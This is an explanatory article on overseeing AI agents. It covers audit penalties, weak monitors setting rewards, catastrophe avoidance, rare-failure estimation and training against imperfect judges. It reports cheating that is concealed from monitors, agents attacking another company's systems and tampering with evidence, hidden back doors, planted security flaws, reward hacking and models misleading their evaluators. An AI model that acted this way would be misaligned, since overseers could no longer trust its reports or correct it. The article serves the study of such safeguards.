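If the overseer raises the audit rate to 50%, the expected penalty for open cheating rises to 2.5. The expected loss from hiding is now 1.5, with 1 from the effort of concealment and 0.5 from the remaining risk of a penalty. The agent with less to gain stops cheating. The other keeps cheating but hides it, and the overseer catches it only 10% of the time, half as often as before the increase. Gans and Holden show that the harm such an agent does to other people can also rise.

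Gans and Holden's results are about agents that understand the audit rules and respond to expected penalties. They acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change what an AI agent prefers to do, and the experiments with GRPO show one way a penalty can fail to do so.

### Credit for stopping

The incentive to cheat is especially strong when a task has no honest solution. Suppose an agent earns nothing by stopping, loses only the reward if caught cheating, and has a way to cheat that doesn't itself reduce its reward. Trying to cheat then never lowers its expected reward, and raises it unless the overseer is certain to catch it. Hochberg models this choice as natural selection, in which training makes the behaviour that earns the most reward more common.

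In an example with invented numbers, a completed task earns the agent 1. Effort reduces this payoff by 0.1 for honest work, 0.05 for cheating, and another 0.05 for concealing the cheating. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Caught cheats lose the reward | Caught cheats also pay a fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
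| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −3.55 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking away the reward makes honest work the best choice on tasks the agent knows it can solve, but on impossible tasks the agent switches from open to concealed cheating. It will also conceal its cheating when it only suspects that a task is impossible. If it sees a 20% chance of that, honest work is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, less than the 0.80 for concealed cheating. With these numbers, concealed cheating is the better choice whenever the agent puts the chance above about 11%.

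A fine could stop the concealed cheating too, but it would have to exceed 8. That threshold again comes from Saunders's formula, with the agent's own costs subtracted. The developer cannot calculate the fine from the monitor's reports, because they do not show how many concealed cheats the monitor misses.

The developer can also remove the incentive to cheat by rewarding the agent for stopping. With the penalty at 4, concealed cheating has an expected value of 0.40, so a reward of 0.50 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible makes reporting the better choice. However, this reward might lead an unsure agent to give up too soon. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving the task, honest work has an expected value of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for reporting. The developer can prevent this by checking half of all reports and giving no reward for those found to be false, which lowers the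 expected value of reporting such a task to 0.375.

The most direct remedy is to fix the flaw the agent exploits, so that cheating earns no reward even when the monitor misses it. But developers can fix only the flaws they know about, which are mostly those their monitors can detect.

Developers who penalize cheating also need to find out whether the penalty stopped it or led the agent to hide it. Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with a second monitor that plays no part in training. Suppose an agent openly cheats in 20% of episodes, and both monitors catch 90% of these, so each flags 18% of all episodes. If the agent then cheats just as often but conceals it, the training monitor might catch only 10% of the cheating and flag 2% of episodes. If the second monitor catches half, it would still flag 10%. If the agent had stopped cheating, both figures would have fallen. The test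 depends on the second monitor catching concealed cheating that the first misses.

An incident in July 2026 shows how a scoring rule can make these problems worse. AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Gans and Holden point out that the grader gave credit only for a correct answer, so an agent that stopped earned nothing. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, but the grader made none. The worst punishment they anticipated was disqualification, which would have made them lose no more than the credit for the task, and agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. Because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, the agents could also benefit from finding out how it worked.

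Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden conclude that the failures lay in the size of the penalty and the timing of the random draw, both of which the developer controls. The tasks also added to the temptation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and Hochberg notes that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

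OpenAI has since started changing its graders so that they also reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It does not change the rewards of training episodes that its misalignment monitors flag, because a penalty might teach its models to hide from the monitors. Any reward an agent gets by cheating therefore stays in place unless another grader removes it.

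### Letting a weaker monitor set the reward

Audits and fines leave the human in control of the reward. A human who cannot keep up with the agent might give some of that control to a second AI system that is weaker than the agent but easier to trust. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse how much power to give such a monitor when its aims are slightly wrong.

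The model is abstract, but it fits an agent that controls the heating in a building. Each day the right setting is θ, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent, called the strong actor, observes θ and chooses a setting a. The human's loss is the squared error, (a − θ)². The actor prefers the setting θ + b, which is too warm by b, and the monitor prefers θ + w, which is too warm by w. The monitor does not observe θ and cannot control the heating, but it knows b.

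The human can give the monitor one of three powers. Take b = 0.3 and w = 0.1.

With yes-or-no approval, the monitor either lets the actor choose the setting or imposes a fixed setting of 0.5. If it approves, the actor chooses θ + 0.3 and the human's loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The fixed setting gives the human an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, so the human would prefer the monitor to refuse. But the monitor compares its own losses, which are (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 from approving and 1/12 + 0.1² ≈ 0.093 from refusing, so it approves.

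The human can instead let the monitor limit the actor's choices. The best limit for the monitor is a maximum setting of 1 + 2w − b = 0.9. When θ is below 0.6, the actor still overheats the building by 0.3. On other days it chooses the maximum, and the human's average loss falls to about 0.063. A monitor with no bias would set the limit at 0.7, reducing the loss to 0.054.

Reward design gives the monitor the most power. It can add any reward r(a) to the actor's own preferences, and its best choice is to charge the actor for heat:

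r(a) = −2(b − w)a = −0.4a.

The actor now maximises −(a − θ − 0.3)² − 0.4a. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = θ + 0.1, which is the monitor's preferred action. The human's loss is w² = 0.01, and it would be the same whatever the actor's bias.

If the actor has no bias, the order changes. A monitor with the power to approve lets the actor choose θ, and the human loses nothing. A monitor that can limit settings imposes a minimum of 0.2, which keeps the building too warm on some days. A monitor that designs the reward rewards the actor for adding 0.1 every day.

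| Monitor's power | Human's loss if b = 0.3 | Human's loss if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no approval | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limits on settings | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A human who does not know the actor's bias, b, has to choose based on how likely each value is. If b is either 0 or 0.3, approval is best when the probability of 0.3 is below about 9%, limits are best between 9% and 12%, and reward design is best above 12%. So the case for letting a weaker system set the reward gets stronger as the human trusts the actor less, and weaker as the monitor's own bias grows.

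Bergemann and colleagues also show how the human can remove the effect of the monitor's bias by restricting the monitor to a menu of rewards. Each reward on the menu exactly cancels one possible value of b, so the monitor in effect reports the actor's bias when it chooses a reward. A monitor with w = 0.1 would like to report 0.2 when b is 0.3, because that would leave the building 0.1 too warm.

To prevent this, every reward on the menu also allows two absurd settings, such as 1.8 and −0.8. The human calibrates the rewards for these settings so that the actor avoids both if the monitor has reported the truth. If the monitor reports 0.2, the actor will choose 1.8 on the 10% of days when θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then about 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it had reported the truth. It therefore reports the truth, and the actor chooses θ. The human needs to know only an upper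 limit on the size of w.

The monitor achieves this with little understanding of the task, but the result assumes that it sees b perfectly. If the monitor honestly mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.25, the actor will choose 1.8 on 5% of days, and the human's loss will rise from 0 to about 0.036. The menu protects the human from a biased monitor but makes an inaccurate one more harmful, since the same mistake would produce a loss of only 0.0225 under ordinary reward design.

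An actor that could disguise its bias would do better still. If it appeared to share the monitor's bias of 0.1, the monitor would find nothing to correct and add no reward. The actor would then overheat the building by 0.3, and the human's loss would be 0.09, the same as under approval. If the actor appeared to have no bias, the monitor would reward it for adding heat, and the loss would be 0.16.

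The model also assumes that the actor's preferences are fixed, that the monitor knows exactly how strongly the actor responds to a reward, and that the decision is a single number. Real training changes what an agent tends to do, and few people could quantify how far a language model's aims differ from their own. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a monitor might infer the actor's bias from its written reasoning, but this would work only while that reasoning stayed candid.

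## Avoiding catastrophes that must not happen even once

Audits and penalties can make misbehaviour rarer, but they come only after the agent has misbehaved, which is too late for some actions. Christiano uses "catastrophe" for an event so bad that people will not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding down a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. The agent has to learn to avoid such events without ever causing one.

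### Why a good average is not enough

Ordinary training maximises average reward, which a rare disaster barely changes. Suppose one agent earns 0.90 in every episode, and another earns 0.95 except that once in a million episodes it kills someone and earns 0. The second agent's average is about 0.949999, so training selects the second agent.

The usual theoretical guarantees do not rule out catastrophes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most of them ensure only that the average loss per decision will approach zero. An agent that makes 10 disastrous mistakes in its first 100 decisions and 1,000 in its first million is on course to meet that standard, because its error rate has fallen from 10% to 0.1%.

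Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply where ordinary theory adds. If μₜ is the probability that decision t avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through T decisions safely is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent whose decisions are each 99.9% safe has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them.

Rare feedback lets an agent make more bad decisions before it is corrected. Many learning algorithms are proven to make only a limited number of mistakes, but a mistake counts towards the limit only if the learner gets feedback on it. Christiano works out the consequence in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016). If the overseer reviews a random 1% of decisions, an agent with a bad habit will make an average of 0.99/0.01 = 99 bad decisions before the one that gets corrected. A proof that the agent will make at most ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000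 bad decisions.

Those decisions could also come at the worst possible time. Christiano described a model that does well in training only to survive selection, and then behaves differently once the stakes are high. He called this scenario outlandish but did not know whether it could be ruled out.

Testing the agent before release helps less than one might expect. If it fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, testers need this chance to be no more than 5% when p is exactly one in a million, which gives

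n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3.0/0.000001 ≈ 3 million clean trials.

If a person took one minute to check each trial, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time employment. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test. A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with that rate and a million queries a day would produce an average of one harmful output a day.

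### Learning from catastrophes that never happened

In May 2016, Christiano proposed a model called learning with catastrophes. The agent acts in episodes and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each. During training, the designers also have an oracle that can tell whether an episode's transcript is catastrophic. The oracle might be a quality-assurance analyst who reads the transcript.

The transcript can come from a real or an invented episode. Designers can invent a scene in which a child runs into the road, see what the agent would do, and show the result to the oracle. Training can therefore start before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent is acting in the world, it cannot consult the oracle, because an analyst has no time to review each turn of the steering wheel.

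The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

- The agent made a catastrophically bad decision. A car that stops at a red light and is crushed by a falling tree has not made one.
- The agent's observations were plausible, so that people have a right to expect it to cope with them. Designers need not worry about how a car would respond to a street that could not exist.

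Christiano separately measures an algorithm's probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs, so no amount of reward can make up for a catastrophe. The target for reward is slightly lower than usual, because the agent should do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, even if a reckless policy would earn more.

In the online version, the agent learns while it acts in the world, and a single real catastrophe means the algorithm has failed. In the batch version, the agent first goes through many training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its reward and catastrophe rate in later use matter. The batch version suits an agent that can do all its learning in a simulator.

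### Searching for failures first

With unlimited access to the oracle, designers could "harden" any competent learning algorithm by running a loop before every real episode:

1. Search through all possible environments, running the agent in each one.
2. If any of them leads to a catastrophic transcript, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If none does, let the agent begin the real episode.

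This loop must eventually stop finding catastrophes, because the agent learns something from each one and a competent agent has a limited amount to learn. Christiano's upper limit on the number found is the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

A simple case shows why the number of catastrophic choices is limited. Suppose each episode is one choice between two actions, and the designers have 1,000 candidate policies, at least one of which is always safe. The agent does whatever most of the remaining candidates recommend. Whenever its choice is catastrophic, at least half of the remaining candidates recommended it, and the agent discards them. It can make at most nine catastrophic choices, since a tenth would leave no candidates. These choices all happen inside the loop, where they hurt nobody.

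The search in step 1 is the difficult part. If an episode has 20 steps and the environment can show the agent any of ten things at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 3,000 years, and each extra step in the episode would multiply that by ten.

Christiano's most obvious remedy was to replace the exhaustive search with a second agent, the adversary, which acts as the environment. This is a form of adversarial training, in which designers look for inputs that a model handles badly and train it on them. The agent and the adversary take turns, and the oracle judges the transcript. If the transcript is catastrophic, the agent gets −1, the adversary gets +1, and the count of clean games resets to zero. Otherwise, the adversary gets −1 and the count goes up by one. The real episode begins after N clean games in a row.

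A good adversary makes rare failures common enough to find. Suppose the agent fails in one real episode in a million, but the adversary can cause that failure in 1% of games. By the same formula as before, about 300 games without a failure give 95% confidence that the adversary's success rate has fallen below 1%. Ordinary testing would take 3 million trials to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate with the same confidence. But if the adversary never produces the dangerous situation, no number of games will reveal it. Christiano hoped that a failure the adversary could not cause would not occur in the real environment either, but he thought the method had serious problems and would not work on its own.

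*Online Learning 2* presents an idea of Jessica Taylor's and shows how good the search for dangerous situations has to be. Designers guess which situations are dangerous and test candidate policies on those. The guess must contain "a grain of truth", meaning that for some known number a, it gives each situation at least 1/a of the probability that the situation has among actual catastrophes. The number of tests needed then depends on a, not on how rare catastrophes are. The proof gives an upper bound that grows with a², though Taylor thought this could be improved.

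If a is 100, say, designers can use a fairly poor guess. But the guess has to hold for every candidate policy, including those that fail in ways nobody has imagined, and *Online Learning 2* says this may be very difficult. The tests must also be harmless, and they would not be if an agent could escape from its simulator.

### Bad luck and hidden harm

Christiano's model assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Shah objected that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could calculate, and the oracle judges only by outcomes, then for any outcome the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. In that case no policy is safe, so the loop never ends.

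Designers can avoid this by limiting what the environment may do or by having the oracle judge the agent's decisions as well as the results. Christiano's first condition suggests judging decisions, but Shah noted that this changes the agent's goal from ensuring that no disaster happens to never doing anything that could be known in advance to cause one. A car trained this way might still kill someone through a fault that neither it nor the oracle could have foreseen.

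The oracle can also miss harm that the agent foresees. Suppose an agent that maintains a bank's software adds a back door that looks like an ordinary bug fix. A human analyst reads the transcript and labels it safe, so the agent is not penalised. In the adversarial game, the adversary also loses a point for finding the situation, so it learns to look elsewhere, and playing more games would make this worse.

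Christiano accepted that a person could serve as the oracle only for weak systems. For a powerful agent, the oracle should be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent and has solved the problem of informed oversight. Learning with catastrophes therefore reduces how often the overseer must be consulted during use, but requires even better judgement from the overseer during training.

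### Blocking an agent that plays Atari

In an early experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (*Trial without Error*, 2017) had a human watch an agent learn three Atari games. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one before it took effect, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the team trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and the Blocker took over for the rest of training.

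The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. In both games, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agent still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

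Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment, which let it replay the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer, the Coyote, in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker had not learned to recognise danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

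Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet the agent never completely stopped causing catastrophes. The team traced the problem in Pong to forgetting. Once the agent had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it stopped seeing examples of what happened there and gradually forgot to avoid it. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

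Blocking every catastrophe takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of human oversight, at 0.8 seconds per frame and 166 frames per catastrophe. Catastrophes were this frequent because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. An agent that had already learned to avoid it would try only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days. A person therefore has to watch a safer agent for longer to learn what its remaining failures look like, unless someone deliberately searches for them.

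### Paying people to find failures

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a deliberate search for failures. One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a second, the classifier, was meant to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. The team counted letting an injury through as a catastrophe. They paid contractors to write sentences describing injuries that the classifier would accept, added automatic paraphrases, and retrained the classifier on both. The contractors then attacked again with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

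After this training, the classifier was harder to fool with attacks of this kind. Contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20.

The researchers could not detect any improvement on ordinary stories. Their test set contained 100,033 randomly chosen examples, of which 2,447 involved injuries. The original classifier missed two of these 2,447, and the three later versions missed three, two and two. The team had set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence to which the classifier assigned even a 0.2% chance of involving an injury. This also removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people liked the stories just as much.

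A few months later, Redwood Research, which ran the project, published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which it regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Redwood had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and one researcher took only about 40 minutes to write a sentence describing a character's violent death that the classifier rated 0.10% likely to be injurious.

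Redwood suspected the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst cases. Redwood thought retraining after every small batch of attacks would have forced contractors to find new tactics.

The task may also have poorly represented the disasters that matter most. The classifier could fail because it did not recognise that a sentence described an injury, and a larger model would have made fewer such mistakes. Redwood was more worried about catastrophes that take skill, such as an AI system breaking into its own data centre and showing the operators false readings. An agent capable of that should easily be able to avoid doing it, if training gives it the right incentives. Redwood called this one of its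 core reasons for optimism about alignment. Despite the disappointing result, it still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent such catastrophes.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Ziegler and colleagues could not tell whether their classifier had improved, because two misses and three are practically the same result. Several teams have since looked for ways to measure rare failures without running millions of trials.

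One way to estimate how often a rare failure happens is to make it common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version and sample answers from it. They then use importance sampling, weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and the original would give each of them a thousandth as often. The estimated rate is then 50/500 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure this rate with any precision. In the paper's tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

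These rates matter because one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but after 10,000 attempts at each question, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0%. Rewording a question innocently could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

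*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies failures that developers have tried to train away. In its main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without the code's running time revealing anything about them. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures. This means the failure rate is probably below 0.15%, but it doesn't show whether the safety training helped.

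The method compares the model before and after safety training and pushes its word probabilities in the opposite direction, past the original model, until failures become common. Let α be the distance along this path, with the safety-trained model at −1 and the original at 0. At α = 4.5, the model failed 124 times in 1,024 attempts, or 12.1%. The logarithm of the failure rate falls in a roughly straight line as α decreases, and the researchers can estimate its slope from the same 124 failures. If the slope were 1.5, for instance, the rate for the safety-trained model would be

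0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5) ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, the method can estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. When a failure can take several forms, the altered model may not produce all of them. In such cases, extrapolating along the slope avoided the large errors that importance sampling made with the same answers.

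Both methods need access to the model's internals or its word probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also uses internal signals, but it samples only from the original model and puts more of its sampling into unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event from the model's answers alone, by breaking the event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts lead to a long answer, 10% of those to a very long one, and so on for four stages, the probability of the most extreme answer is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Adversarial attacks can also find such answers, but they do not measure how often they would occur. The prompts come from an artificial distribution,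 so the results are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often a failure will happen in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make that prediction in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would respond in some harmful way, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to estimate the highest risk in a much larger set. The logarithm of the highest risk tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The table gives an invented case in which it shrinks by a third.

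| Number of queries | Risk of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but could still predict failures at 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In another set of tests, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, an error that would give developers false confidence. The method also depends on later queries resembling the test queries, but attackers change their approach when it fails, and a capable agent may meet situations that no test included.

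A method that finds no failures may return an estimate of exactly zero, which is dangerous to believe. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a grading method that can handle estimates of zero and penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

All these methods depend on someone or something recognising a failure, so they would all miss the back door in the bank's software. They also measure a failure rate, and a low rate doesn't rule out failure. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would still fail about ten times a day if it were used a million times a day.

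### Limits on harm while the agent acts

Other researchers try to limit harm during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weak overseers score each action an agent proposes. The system then chooses the action a with the highest value of

U(a) − λΔ(a),

where U here is the agent's own rating of the action, not its true utility, and Δ measures how far the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action it changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if not, α is the harm rate the designers will tolerate, and η is the step size.

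Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm after t + 1 actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is a level at which the system always chooses the default. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the default is harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it.

In one test, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 fix bugs in real software and secretly told it to put a security flaw in about half of its most thorough fixes. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed the fixes, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

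| Policy | Fixes with a planted flaw | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target harm rate of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target harm rate of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always use the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Weak overseers kept a stronger agent close to the chosen rate, although most of the benefit of its extra effort was lost. This approach is a problem for catastrophes because the system learns how cautious to be from the harm it does. At a target of 1%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.99η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01η, so 99 harmless actions cancel the effect of one harmful action, and the system may then do harm again. Setting the target to 0% would stop λ from falling, but the formula would still allow at least one harmful action unless the system began by always choosing the default. Overman and Bayati say their method is not as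 well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

An agent that can ask for help does not have to learn from its own disasters. In the model used by Plaut and colleagues, unlike in Christiano's, the agent can ask a mentor what to do at any point. The agent never learns how risky its actions were, but it knows that a choice that was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. This is because the extra risk of copying the mentor's earlier choice is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number.

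Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that does not keep asking for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for the agent to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, their algorithm asks for help less and less often, and its total chance of catastrophe, not just the average per decision, approaches the mentor's. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic rule as acting alone in familiar situations and asking for help in all others.

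The longer an agent will run, the stricter it has to be about which situations it treats as familiar. If copying an earlier answer adds a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe each time, doing so ten times adds a risk of about 0.1%, but doing so 10,000 times adds a risk of about 63%.

The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's judgment. An agent that asks a doctor about every unfamiliar patient will eventually be nearly as safe as the doctor, but it will also copy the doctor's dangerous mistakes. An agent more capable than its mentor may be able to predict that the recommended action would be a disaster, but nothing in the algorithm would lead it to object.

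## What happens when an agent is trained against a fallible judge

An agent that copies a mentor repeats the mentor's mistakes. Training an agent on a judge's scores can do more damage, because it favours whichever of the judge's mistakes give the agent the highest scores. Some of the judge's mistakes only slow learning, while others make the agent worse than it was before training.

### Errors that fall at random

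Suppose a judge passes wrong answers with probability α and fails right ones with probability β, whatever the answer says. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. If the agent is right with probability q, its expected reward is

q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α = α + (1 − α − β)q.

While α + β is below 1, the average reward increases with q, so the best policy is the same as under a perfect judge. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, an agent that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62, and one that is right 80% of the time receives 0.76. The judge's errors shrink the difference between the two agents' average rewards from 0.20 to 0.14 but do not reverse it.

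Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect training with GRPO. Write J for 1 − α − β and p for the share of the agent's answers that are wrong. In their model, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. While J stays positive, the judge's errors affect how fast the agent learns but not where it ends up.

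The slowdown can still be large. Under a perfect judge, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the judge sometimes marks right answers wrong, p falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors by a factor of ten then takes about ten times as much training time, instead of about three times as much.

Experiments with randomly flipped rewards broadly support the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a model on Python problems, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a single run on programming problems for each of many combinations of error rates. The model's best average score on the tests was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where J is 0.

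Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that the tolerance has limits. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still 0.4. At the same value of J, passing wrong answers did more harm than failing right ones. In another study, with a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

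Some of these results may also reflect the model more than the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same mathematics test from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during its original training. It could reconstruct the rest of a problem from the first 60% for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained an agent used a Qwen model.

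### Errors the agent can learn to cause

Real judges tend to make systematic errors. Suppose the judge in the first example accepts one kind of wrong answer 95% of the time. An agent that always gives this kind of answer earns an average reward of 0.95, while an agent that answers honestly and is right 60% of the time earns 0.62. Even an agent that was always right would earn only 0.90, because the judge rejects 10% of right answers.

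A test of the judge before training could easily miss this. If only 1% of wrong answers are of the favoured kind, and the judge passes 19.2% of the others, it passes 20% of wrong answers overall. Once training has led the agent to give only the favoured kind of wrong answer, α is 0.95 and α + β is 1.05, so the judge rewards the agent's wrong answers more often than right ones.

An agent can exploit a flaw in its judge without intending to deceive it. Christiano had hoped that an overseer who could see the agent's reasoning would notice it planning to exploit such a flaw. Wei Dai pointed out that the agent may have no such plan. It could be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger the flaw, and thinking that way only because training reinforced whatever scored well.

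Hubinger answered that training changes an agent gradually, so an overseer who inspects successive versions could catch the problem early and retrain from that point. He granted that this would fail if every intermediate version looked acceptable. Dai added that even an unsophisticated training process might eventually find every flaw if it had enough computation.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested different patterns of error. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that had the right answers, and introduced one fault into it at a time. Random errors slowed training but mostly had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common format, the models stopped using that format and caught up.

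Passing wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, the models learned to get close and then stopped improving. By about step 50 the checker was passing nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers earned the same reward and the models had little left to learn from.

In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and the effect on accuracy depended on the word. One word fitted easily at the start of an ordinary solution, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker. Another word led the model into a different style of answer in which it made up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy can collapse like this even if the checker passes very few wrong answers at the start of training.

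A checker that makes more errors can do less harm. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau.

Some faults in real checkers are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs through, but these programs did not become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. A likely reason is that each set of tests missed different bugs, so no single type of mistake was rewarded on every problem.

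### Answers that become more convincing

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained an agent against one of the smaller models, the agent's true score rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Among the imitating models, larger ones were less prone to it.

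People are vulnerable too. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training a language model on human feedback can teach it to mislead its evaluators, making its answers more convincing but not more correct.

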